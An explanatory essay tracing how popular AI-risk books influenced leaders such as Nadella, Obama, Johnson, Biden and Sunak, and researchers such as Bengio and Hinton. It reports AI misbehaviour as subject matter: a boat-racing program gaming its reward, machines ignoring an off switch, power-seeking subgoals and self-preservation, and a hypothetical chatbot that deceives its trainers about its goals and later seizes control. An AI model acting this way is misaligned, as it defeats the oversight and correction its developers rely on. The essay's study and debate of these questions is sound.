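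Ignoring the off switch is harmless if the machine is right. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't let a toddler turn off the engine on a motorway. But if the machine has confidently learned the wrong thing, ignoring the switch is disastrous, because the switch exists for exactly that situation. Russell replies that designers must make the machine give some probability, however small, to every logically possible set of human preferences. The machine can then never become completely certain, so an owner lunging for the switch will always count as evidence that it has made a mistake.

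The reply is right in principle, but a machine may need a lot of evidence before it gives much weight to a one-in-a-million possibility. Nobody in 2019 knew how to put such broad uncertainty into a powerful learning system, and engineers still can't write it directly into the neural networks behind today's chatbots, so *Human Compatible* is best read as a proposal for research. It was also a more hopeful book for a politician than *Superintelligence* because it suggested a remedy, though a reviewer in *The Times* of London complained that the technical parts were too difficult.

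### How The Alignment Problem makes its case

Brian Christian had studied computer science at Brown University and written two earlier books about computers and people. *The Alignment Problem* came out in the United States in October 2020. Bostrom and Russell mostly reason about machines that don't exist yet, but Christian works from real cases, such as sexist translation software and a program that cheated at computer games.

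Much of *The Alignment Problem* is about bias. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were about twice as likely as white people to have been marked as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. Researchers then proved that both sides could be right, and that a risk score usually cannot satisfy both standards at once.

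A made-up example shows why. Suppose that, in two groups of 100 defendants, 50 people in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. A tool seems fair because its labels mean the same thing in both groups: 60 per cent of the people it calls high risk reoffend, as do 10 per cent of those it calls low risk. To do this, it must call 80 people high risk in the first group and 20 in the second. In the first group, 32 of the 50 people who will not reoffend get the high-risk label, or 64 per cent. In the second, 8 of 80 do, or 10 per cent. Better programming can't remove this conflict; somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

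Other chapters deal with badly chosen rewards. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points would reflect how well it raced. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it still outscored human players. This is a real example, with a public video, of the same kind of error as Bostrom's hypothetical machine that paralyses faces into smiles.

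Christian also asks whether machines could avoid such errors by copying people. Around 1990, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University taught a neural network to steer a van by showing it how a human drove. Good drivers stay in the middle of the lane, so the network had few chances to learn how to recover from drifting. A small mistake would take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it was likely to make a bigger one. One later remedy was to let the machine drive, record the situations it got into, and have a person show what to do in each. In another approach, people who couldn't do a backflip taught a simulated robot to do one by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips. OpenAI later used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

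Christian's examples are real, so a sceptical executive can check them. That executive could accept every case in the book, decide to test products more carefully, and still think superintelligence is a fantasy. Christian writes little about extinction. He discusses researchers who study discrimination alongside those who worry about losing control of AI, and argues that both are trying to get machines to do what people really want.

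### Satya Nadella's five books

On 15 November 2021 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, named *The Alignment Problem* as one of five books that had inspired him that year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research group that Russell founded at Berkeley, quotes him in *Brian Christian* (2021) as calling the book "clear and compelling" and praising it for moving "from the theoretical to the practical". Nadella wrote the list for the magazine *Fast Company*, and Carnevale (2021) gives it in full in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella offers reading list for tech and leadership knowledge*. The other four books were a life of the philosopher Kierkegaard, essays by the designer Buckminster Fuller, and books on diversity and on economic growth.

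This is a confirmed recommendation, the second step on the five-step scale. It is fairly specific because Nadella described the book's aim, so he or somebody on his staff knew its contents. But he recommends a lot of books. Quartz counted five in a half-hour interview at Davos in January 2020. Business Insider reported that he told *Fast Company* he reads "a few pages here or a few pages there" and finishes only some books.

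Nadella was interested in the values behind AI long before Christian wrote about them. In a June 2016 essay, he urged people to discuss the values of those who build AI rather than whether the technology is good or evil, according to Dice's *Microsoft CEO* (2016). The essay cited *Machines of Loving Grace* by the journalist John Markoff, OnMSFT's *Satya Nadella* reports. Microsoft also made its most important AI decision, to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, in July 2019, fifteen months before *The Alignment Problem* came out.

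There is little sign that the book influenced what Nadella did afterwards. In February 2023, as Microsoft was adding OpenAI's technology to its search engine, he told CBS that people should discuss where they use AI "before we even talk about alignment and safety". Fortune (2023) reports that he wanted to use AI first for tasks that people understand well and can take over if something goes wrong. "Alignment" was Christian's key word, but Nadella's partners at OpenAI used it every day by then, so he may not have picked it up from the book.

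Nadella's endorsement helped *The Alignment Problem* more than the book visibly influenced Microsoft. Christian's page for the book displays it alongside one from Jaan Tallinn, who called the book "captivating" and had already funded AI safety research for years when it came out.

### Barack Obama and Life 3.0

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, published in August 2017, is the most accessible of these books and the least insistent on a single conclusion. Its title refers to the last of three stages of life. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because evolution determines their bodies and behaviour. People are Life 2.0, because they can learn new skills and ideas but can't redesign their bodies much. Life 3.0 would redesign its body as well as its behaviour, and Tegmark thinks advanced AI could be the first example.

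Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* with a story about a company that secretly builds a superintelligent machine, makes a fortune from films the machine produces, and gradually takes over the world. He then describes twelve possible futures. In one, a machine rules as a kindly dictator. In another, people keep a superintelligence locked up and make it work for them, and in a third, machines keep a few humans as if in a zoo. In others, people destroy themselves before superintelligence arrives or give up advanced technology. Tegmark agrees with Bostrom about the source of the danger, but he mainly wants readers to decide which future they would like, and he invites them to say so on his institute's website. *The Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer thought this noble but naive.

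Obama put *Life 3.0* on his list of favourites for 2018. He posted the list on Facebook on 28 December, according to Axios' *Barack Obama's 2018 favorites include Michelle's book and Cardi B* (2018). BuzzFeed News' *Here’s Everything Barack Obama Read, Watched, And Listened To In 2018* reproduces the list, which has *Life 3.0* among eleven titles below his wife's memoir. Obama gave no reason for choosing the book, and the post doesn't show which of Tegmark's futures, if any, worried him. He had left office almost two years earlier, so the book could not have affected his administration.

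While president, Obama told *Wired* in October 2016 that "all of us have spoken to folks like Elon Musk" about superintelligent machines. This makes Musk's later claim that he took his fears to Obama at least partly credible. It also means that Obama had heard the argument in person from a famous reader of *Superintelligence*, yet still told his security advisers to worry more about nearer dangers. Because he knew the argument and thought it could wait, his case does not support the idea that giving a president the right book would have changed American policy.

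### Boris Johnson and The Precipice

Toby Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020. He argues that the first atomic bomb, in 1945, began a uniquely dangerous period in which people are gaining the power to destroy themselves before they have the wisdom to avoid it. He estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest risk is AI that escapes human control, at one in ten. He gives engineered pandemics one in thirty, and climate change and nuclear war one in a thousand each. These are his own rough judgements, and he warns that some could be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction.

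As far as the public record shows, Ord was the only one of these writers whom a serving head of government quoted at the United Nations in this period. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, given on 22 September 2021, Johnson (2021) said that a typical mammal species lasts a million years and that humanity has used 200,000 of them. If the million years were an eighty-year human life, he said, humanity would be sixteen. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble".

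The comparison with a reckless teenager also comes from *The Precipice*, though Johnson didn't name the book. So he, or a speechwriter, used Ord's framing at some length, which is the third step on the scale. But the speech, given before the climate summit in Glasgow that November, argued for cutting carbon emissions, and UN News (2021) reported it as an appeal about damage to the planet. Johnson mentioned AI once, when he praised start-ups that use it to produce food. Ord considers climate change a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe.

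Johnson already knew that people feared AI before *The Precipice* was published. In a speech to the same assembly six months earlier, in September 2019, he had joked about "pink-eyed terminators" sent from the future to cull humanity. On the day of the 2021 speech, his government also published a national AI strategy in which ministers promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously. No published document connects that promise to Ord's book. Advisers who had read Ord might have contributed to both the speech and the strategy, but this is unconfirmed.

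### The books on Xi Jinping's shelf

Two AI books were visible behind Xi Jinping, China's leader, in the video of his New Year address for 2018. Viewers study his shelves every January, and Quartz listed other recent additions or rearrangements they had noticed, including *The Communist Manifesto*, the *Odyssey* and Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. A book's presence on the shelves does not show that it influenced policy.

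The AI books on Xi Jinping's bookshelf were *The Master Algorithm* by Pedro Domingos and *Augmented* by the futurist Brett King. China Daily's *Xi's bookshelf illustrates goal of developing AI powerhouse* (2018) describes the first as an account of how machine learning is remaking business, politics, science and war, and the second as a forecast of technological change over twenty years. Neither is a warning about superintelligence, and Domingos mocks such warnings, writing that the real problem with computers is that they are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

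At most, the two books on Xi's shelf reflected a policy his government had already adopted, and they gave no indication that he had opened either one. In July 2017, five months before the broadcast, China's government had announced a plan to lead the world in AI. The World Economic Forum's *Why the world should pay attention to Xi Jinping's bookshelf* (2018) considered the new titles unsurprising after his speech to the party congress in October 2017. Officials who arrange a set for a national broadcast can also choose the books. If *Superintelligence* had been on the shelf instead, people who worry about AI would surely have cited it as evidence that Xi shared their concern, but the same doubts would have applied.

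Domingos's *The Master Algorithm* reached powerful readers. Gates recommended it together with *Superintelligence* in 2016, and it is the only popular book about AI among the references of that year's White House report, which cited it for its division of AI researchers into five "tribes". Domingos probably explained how the technology works to more officials than Bostrom did, but a book that helps people understand machine learning leaves much less trace in public argument than one that tells them to fear it. Counting only bookshelves, reading lists and citations could therefore make his influence on governments look greater than Bostrom's.

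### How Russell reached the BBC and the Senate

Russell gained the most prominent platforms of the writers discussed here. The BBC chose him to give the 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual series on its main speech radio station. His four talks that December were titled *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. The first introduced the problem of control, and the next two covered weapons and jobs. In the last, he explained the remedy from *Human Compatible*, building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

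On 25 July 2023 Russell testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Yoshua Bengio, who had read *Human Compatible*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell again explained why machines more capable than people would be hard to control, but he asked the senators for measures they could legislate: a regulator, a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, and mandatory shutdown of any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. The shutdown proposal also concerns an off switch, but a law requiring companies to install one would not stop a machine from disabling it.

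These invitations came after *Human Compatible*, but the BBC and the Senate could have found Russell and his argument without it. Most of his authority predated the book. He and Peter Norvig had published the leading textbook on AI in 1995, and the 2016 White House report used it to explain what AI is. Russell also helped to organise the research agenda that accompanied the Puerto Rico letter in 2015, and he presented his three principles in a TED talk in 2017, two years before they appeared in the book.

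The other Senate witnesses, Bengio and Amodei, were invited without having written a popular book about AI risk. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Amodei ran a leading AI company. The senators evidently wanted witnesses with scientific or commercial standing, and Russell had plenty of scientific standing. Christian, whose book was received at least as warmly as Russell's, spoke in November 2021 to the members' summit of the Linux Foundation, an industry body for open-source software.

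Norvig's case suggests that the textbook alone didn't get Russell the Reith Lectures. Norvig had the same credit for it and had also signed the Puerto Rico letter, but the BBC didn't invite him. He worked at Google and, unlike Russell, hadn't spent years warning the public. *Human Compatible* was part of Russell's campaign and gave him a non-mathematical version of his argument, which he could shorten for radio and for a Senate hearing. A reasonable guess is that his standing got him invited and that writing the book helped him use the invitation better. He would very likely have testified in 2023 without the book. The Reith Lectures are less certain, because producers looking for a lecturer on a broad theme have good reason to choose someone who has just written a readable book about it.

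By then politicians were much more willing to listen than officials had been in 2016. In September 2023, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, noted that superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at a meeting of the UN Security Council. It called claims of imminent superintelligence speculative and advised leaders to concentrate on problems developing more gradually, which is close to what the White House had decided in 2016.

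## 2023 and 2024: what changed minds after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. During the next year, two of the most respected researchers in AI said publicly that they feared for humanity's future, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, held an international summit on the dangers of AI. *Superintelligence* was eight years old when ChatGPT appeared, and *Human Compatible* was three. This delay is a rough test of what a book can do on its own, because if the arguments had been enough, readers should have changed course when they read them.

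### Yoshua Bengio and the book that did not move him

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, wrote in August 2023 that he had read and evaluated Russell's book before publication. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he said that he followed the book's reasoning and became more aware of a possible existential risk, but that it "had not changed my fundamental belief" that AI research was on a good path. When he read the book, he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and his laboratory's systems were too incompetent to feel threatening. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he carried on with his own work.

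Russell's book didn't introduce Bengio to the subject either. Bengio writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in it for about a decade. In a 2017 talk, he asked his audience to "set aside your fears" about AI, according to the New Statesman.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was noticeably better at reasoning, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the computing power and data. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method for giving neural networks the deliberate reasoning they still lacked, which gave him another reason to think they could soon acquire it. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed an open letter asking laboratories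 to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4. He began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

So he went back to the safety literature because of ChatGPT, though he doesn't list what he read. His account depends on memory, but he had little reason to understate the book's effect. Russell was a colleague who had testified beside him in the Senate a few weeks earlier, and crediting Russell would have been more courteous.

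Somebody can accept the argument for years without acting on it if he thinks superhuman AI is unlikely to be built soon. Suppose a researcher sees a 5 per cent chance that anyone will build it within 20 years, and a 20 per cent chance that it would escape control if built. The chance of disaster in that period is then 1 per cent. If, after seeing ChatGPT, he raises the 5 per cent to 50, the chance of disaster rises to 10 per cent, even though his view about control hasn't changed. Bostrom and Russell wrote mainly about control and much less about timing, but Bengio's doubts were mostly about timing.

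### Geoffrey Hinton on digital and biological minds

Hinton had accepted more of the argument than Bengio had, and earlier. According to The New Yorker, in a 2015 conversation he told Bostrom not to expect AI before 2070, placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless" and predicted that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. He worked at Google for almost eight more years. When the New Statesman asked in 2023 why this prospect hadn't alarmed him at the time, he said that people care much more about things that will happen in their children's lifetime.

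Geoffrey Hinton had once thought it would take up to 50 years for AI to outsmart people, but he now tentatively said 5 to 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He had long believed that brains worked better than computers. He changed his estimate mainly because he decided in early 2023 that digital machines can share what they learn in a way no brain could match.

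Engineers can run many identical copies of a neural network on different computers and train each one on different material. Each copy calculates changes to the strengths of its connections, and the copies then combine these changes so that all of them benefit from what each one learned, whereas people have to teach each other slowly, in words. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton compared the copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

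Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits per second. Hinton estimated that ChatGPT had roughly a trillion connections. If each takes 16 bits to store, reciting them all at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years. A data centre link running at 100 gigabits per second could copy them in under three minutes. Copying at that speed could therefore let machines accumulate far more knowledge than any person, with fewer connections than the brain's roughly 100 trillion.

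Hinton's case also relied on instrumental convergence, since faster learning alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that, at a conference that May, Hinton said he expected AI systems to create their own subgoals and to find that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". He could have heard this argument from Bostrom in person, but researchers had discussed it for years, and it is unconfirmed whether he had read *Superintelligence*. He said a conversation with Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, encouraged him to leave Google and speak out.

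LeCun, the third winner of the award, was not persuaded. He tweeted that Hinton had started thinking about these things only a couple of months earlier. Hinton had discussed control with a reporter for The New Yorker in 2015, but his view of how soon the problem would arrive was almost as recent as LeCun said. LeCun had debated the arguments with Russell in 2019 and had seen ChatGPT, but he still thought machines were missing something big.

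### What Biden saw before his executive order

Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" about AI, he would have seen "plenty more to worry about". *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports the remark near the end of a long article. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's AI had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which goes well beyond what Reed said.

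The dates don't support the stronger claim that the film caused Biden's order on AI. The film reached cinemas in July 2023, but Biden had already met civil-society advocates in San Francisco in June and told them to take as long as they needed. His science council and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings over several months. The film may have made the danger more vivid, but his staff would have written an order without it.

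The evidence that demonstrations influenced the order is stronger than the evidence for the film, because it links something Biden saw to a particular provision. Reed recalled that Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, and learned that software could imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of false images and sounds led him to prioritize labelling material made by AI, and the order told the Commerce Department to produce guidance on such labels. The order also made leading developers share safety-test results with the government. That provision is closer to what Bostrom and Russell worried about, but it would be just as useful against fraud or cyberattacks, and Boak and O'Brien don't mention any books.

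### Sunak and a sentence about extinction

Britain's policy changed faster. A government paper in March 2023 mentioned existential risks only briefly, as having high impact but low probability. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety*, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised the executives by asking about a "worrying declaration" they had signed that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit.

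The declaration is a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received money from Open Philanthropy. The signatories called for governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The center published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either Sunak saw it early, which is possible because the executives had agreed to sign, or TIME's sources merged two conversations. Either way, the text that made an impression on the prime minister was a single sentence without supporting reasons. Its force came from its signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies building the technology.

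Sunak announced the summit in June, when policymakers were in what ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) called "a state of panic". In a speech shortly before it opened, he said there was no cause for alarm yet but raised the possibility of a superintelligence that could cause human extinction, the Institute for Government reported. He announced a national AI Safety Institute to test new models. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

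Sunak could have picked up the word "superintelligence" from somewhere other than Bostrom's book of that title. OpenAI's leaders had published an article on governing superintelligence two days before they met him. Neither TIME's account of the meeting nor the Institute for Government's report of the speech mentions a book. That doesn't prove Sunak hadn't read one, since he may have named one elsewhere.

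His advisers are a more promising place to look. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the main AI companies, helped design the government's AI taskforce that spring, according to TIME. In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. He had warned in the *Financial Times* in April about a race towards "God-like AI". He probably also wrote the blog post *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, which describes the prospect of a careless race as terrifying, but this is unconfirmed. If he did, a close reader of Bostrom ran the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and ministers would have heard the book's argument from him, as the theory of two-step flow would predict.

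### Were the books idle, or did they prepare people?

The delay has two plausible explanations. The books may have had almost no effect before ChatGPT, and people who had never read one might have reacted to ChatGPT the same way. Or the books may have already given researchers an argument they could apply quickly, and built up the experts and organisations that governments turned to.

The made-up calculation about Bengio suggests a way to test whether the books prepared people to change their minds. ChatGPT led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. This should have worried those who already thought such AI would be hard to control much more than those who had never considered the question. If the books did prepare people, readers should have changed their minds more often, or sooner, than similar people who hadn't read them.

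| Evidence to look for | If the books were idle | If the books prepared people |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who had and had not read one by 2022 | Both groups changed their minds about equally | Readers changed more often or sooner |
| Drafts and emails from officials in spring 2023 | Arguments come from executives, demonstrations and open letters | Some arguments come from the books or from advisers who had read them |
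| Reasons for inviting particular experts | Prizes and company positions | Also earlier work on the books' subject |

Even the comparison of researchers would need care, because people who chose to read *Superintelligence* were probably more worried already. The best data would come from a survey of what researchers had read and how worried they were before November 2022, repeated with the same people a year later. Officials' emails could settle more about the British case if the government ever released them.

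For Biden, the public evidence favours the explanation that the books made no difference. For Bengio, the evidence is mixed. He read Russell and carried on with his work, but in 2023 he already understood what loss of control meant and only had to revise his estimate of when it might happen. LeCun's case shows that knowing the arguments beforehand didn't guarantee a change of mind. Hinton was ready to change his mind even though there is no record of him reading the books.

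The case that earlier work prepared the way is stronger for organisations. The letter asking for a six-month pause, which had more than 27,000 signatures by early May 2023, came from the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, had written *Life 3.0*. The institute had been organising open letters since 2015 and had received a very large donation from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. A letter and a one-sentence statement could reach heads of government within weeks because people who had accepted the argument years earlier already had staff, money and lists of researchers to call. Books helped to build that network, although donors such as Jaan Tallinn came to the subject another way.

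Without the books, ChatGPT would still have alarmed Hinton, and governments would still have worried about fraud, bias and false images, but they seem less likely to have held a summit that gave so much attention to losing control of AI. ChatGPT wasn't entirely independent of the books either, since two admirers of *Superintelligence* had helped found the company that made it.

### The Coming Wave, a book for people in charge

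In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, published *The Coming Wave* with the writer Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman was then running Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up. He wrote about synthetic biology as well as AI. His main concern was containment, which a description on Literal, a site for readers, defines as "the task of maintaining control over powerful technologies".

Containment is broader than alignment. A machine could do what its user intends and still help that user design a virus, so solving the alignment problem Bostrom described would leave much of Suleyman's containment problem unsolved. Suleyman argues that useful technologies almost always spread, because they become cheaper and easier to use and rivals copy them. Nuclear weapons are the main partial exception, since they are extremely expensive and hard to build. He expects AI and synthetic biology to be much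 harder to hold back. Both improve quickly, have many uses, and could let a small group do enormous damage. AI may also increasingly act without a person directing it.

Governments therefore face a dilemma, because somebody may eventually cause a catastrophe if these technologies spread, but preventing every misuse may require watching everyone all the time. The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", yet Suleyman concludes that it "must be possible". He proposes ten kinds of measures, including safety research, outside audits, treaties and, to buy time, restrictions on the few companies that make advanced chips. His conclusion expresses a need for containment more than it proves that containment is possible. If technologies spread as reliably as he says, audits and treaties might only delay the problem.

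Bill Gates became the book's most useful advocate. In December 2024 he called it "the book I recommend more than any other on AI" and said he recommended it to heads of state and business leaders (Slashdot, *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'*). He praised it for showing the opportunities clearly as well as the risks. He didn't name the heads of state, and there is no evidence that any of them read it. Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, had hired Suleyman in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business.

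Praise also came from another of Suleyman's associates, Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded Inflection with him. Hoffman wrote that for Suleyman "even containment is an entrepreneurial act", according to P2P Foundation's *Coming Wave*. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, who had no such connection, was less enthusiastic. Reviewing the book for a military journal, he considered it an ideal starting point for discussing how to introduce the technology but "overly alarmist", and doubted that it would attract many readers outside technology circles.

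Suleyman could reach officials without a book. His company, Inflection, was one of seven that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, about six weeks before *The Coming Wave* went on sale. The book gave leaders who already knew him or Gates a longer version of what he could tell them in person.

### Marc Andreessen and AI Snake Oil

The warnings of 2023 also produced an organised opposition. In June, Marc Andreessen, whose venture-capital firm invests in AI companies, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that living things have goals because evolution made them fight to survive, and that AI, being mathematics and code, has no such history and would no more come alive than a toaster. He also compared the campaign for AI regulation to the one for Prohibition, which both sincere Baptists and profiteering bootleggers supported. The bootleggers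 in his comparison are AI executives who would gain from rules that keep out smaller competitors. He worried most that China would win the AI race.

When the New Statesman asked Bengio about the toaster remark, he replied "I wish." He said researchers had shown that self-preservation can become a goal even when nobody programs it in. A chess program isn't alive, but it defends its king because it can't win without one. Andreessen's remark about bootleggers is fairer as a warning about executives, some of whom did stand to gain from regulation, though Andreessen had money at stake too. It doesn't apply well to Hinton, who left a senior job so that he could speak freely.

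LeCun's case for optimism is more serious because it addresses control directly. He thought engineers could give a machine an objective that stops it from doing harm. Bengio answered that experience with deep learning had shown that such objectives are very hard to write and that machines find loopholes in them. Their disagreement is about engineering, and people can test it on real systems, unlike the question of whether software is alive.

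It is unconfirmed whether officials read Andreessen's essay, but similar claims later came from inside the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Donald Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, accused Open Philanthropy of paying for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Fortune (2025), he cited as evidence a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China but only 39 per cent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll does not show what caused the difference. Americans had also heard warnings from Hinton, who had spent a decade at Google before he resigned, and from executives whose companies were selling AI.

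Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful case in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), much of which is about software sold as a way to predict what people will do. In one study they discuss, 160 teams of researchers used detailed records of thousands of families to predict how the children's lives would turn out, and the best predictions were barely more accurate than those of a simple formula that used four pieces of information. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that companies sell many such tools to employers, hospitals and courts on false promises.

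On extinction, they argue that AI has become more general through a series of steps that each took a lot of work, so they see no reason to expect one sudden leap. They also expect people to use AI to defend themselves against anyone who misuses it. They therefore want governments to strengthen the likely targets, for example by fixing insecure software, instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of everyone's hands. They think numerical estimates of the chance of extinction are too speculative to guide policy.

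Their objection to the estimates is persuasive, since there are no past superintelligences to count. But a probability that nobody knows could still be large. Bengio recalls a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 per cent and thought it conservative to play this down. Szilard thought it conservative to assume that the reaction would happen and take precautions. Szilard's approach is the suitable one for a government, though Fermi's suits a scientific paper. The argument about defence, like OpenAI's founding plan, depends on a takeoff slow enough for the defenders to keep up.

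Unlike Andreessen, who wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted stricter rules for faulty prediction software. It is also unconfirmed whether any senior official read *AI Snake Oil*. An official who cared more about discrimination and wrongful arrests than about extinction wouldn't have needed the book, because labour and civil-rights groups had pressed Biden's staff on those harms in 2023, a year before it came out.

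## 2025: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is written for officials and the public

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of extinction were too speculative to guide policy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats extinction as the almost certain result of building superintelligence. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 per cent and Soares at "above 95 percent". Little, Brown released the book in the United States on 16 September 2025, and the British edition followed two days later.

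MIRI, where both men work, spent about two decades on technical research into building such machines safely, but lost faith in that plan. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that a MIRI co-founder published a post on 1 April 2022 announcing a new strategy of "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but MIRI's priorities did change around then. MIRI (2025) describes its recent work as raising an alarm, with the book as its main project in 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they hope to rally "enough key decision-makers and regular people" to take AI seriously.

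### Machines that companies grow

In one of the book's parables about the power of intelligence, gods play a board game, each backing a family of species. The god of the apes announces that the game is nearly won, which baffles the others because apes have no claws, armour or poison. The redwood-god can't see how an ape's metabolism could produce rocket fuel. People reached the Moon by thinking, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine that thinks far better than people to find equally surprising ways to achieve its goals.

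In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares "fail to make an evidence-based scientific case for their claims". In a conversation with Becker titled *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence. They don't need an exact definition to argue that a machine could outplay people, because Stockfish beats people at chess without one, but chess is a single skill. A sceptic can fairly ask whether one general ability would make a machine superhuman at politics, biology and war at once, and a loose definition makes that question easy to miss.

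Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that nobody could give such a machine the right aims, because modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". A system's behaviour comes from training, and no developer writes its goals.

Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, accepts this description in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, but doubts that it supports the book's conclusion. She points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky still assumed programmers would build advanced AI by hand, yet he had already decided that it would have alien values. She also thinks that growing AI may make it less alien, because developers train it on human writing, which is full of human values. The book's example of an alien mind is Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. As Collier notes, jealousy is easy to understand,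 and by September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and showed very little hostility of that kind.

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, has answered similar criticism. He argues that a chatbot can behave well enough to keep its customers without being aligned in the way a superintelligence would have to be. He also quotes Yudkowsky on how his fears have changed. In the 2000s Yudkowsky worried that a machine might have nearly all human values but lack one or two, such as music or freedom. He now expects a cruder failure, in which a machine's goals look roughly right during training but lead to completely different behavior in new circumstances.

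Collier's history doesn't refute the book, because Yudkowsky could have found better reasons for a conclusion he already held. But if he was just as sure before anyone had grown a system like ChatGPT, most of his confidence must come from other parts of the argument.

### Goals that nobody chose

The book's main evidence about AI training comes from evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to spread their genes, but it did so by giving them hunger, lust and a desire for status. Those drives now lead people to join monasteries, use contraception and take opioids. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a similar jumble of drives in machines.

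They illustrate this with Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users talking. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's current blog, summarises what happens in four versions of the story once Mink becomes superintelligent:

| What Mink turns out to want | What it does |
|---|---|
| Exactly what its makers rewarded | Cages people and makes them chat with delight around the clock |
| Artificial conversation partners, which it likes better than real ones | Kills everyone and talks to AIs of its own design |
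| Odd strings of text that excite it more than any conversation | Spends eternity having its AIs send them |
| Angry partners, for no reason that anyone could have guessed | Fills its world with angry partners |

The last version is meant as a parallel to the peacock's tail, which nobody would have predicted from the rule that evolution favors animals that leave more offspring. In all four versions, Mink would tell its makers during training that it wanted pleasant chats with people, because that answer keeps the makers happy.

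William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote *Doing Good Better*, thinks the comparison with evolution is much too pessimistic, because engineers can examine a system, test it for particular faults and retrain it, which evolution could not do. He also argues that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic, since a machine with slightly wrong goals might be cautious enough to prefer a deal with people to a risky attempt to seize power.

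Bensinger agrees that engineers have better tools but doubts the tools will be enough if companies race. He says developers mostly patch bad behaviour without finding its cause, and safeguards that hold in English can fail when a user switches to Portuguese. He also doesn't trust caution to restrain a machine, because taking control could be the safer choice for one that expects people to build a rival.

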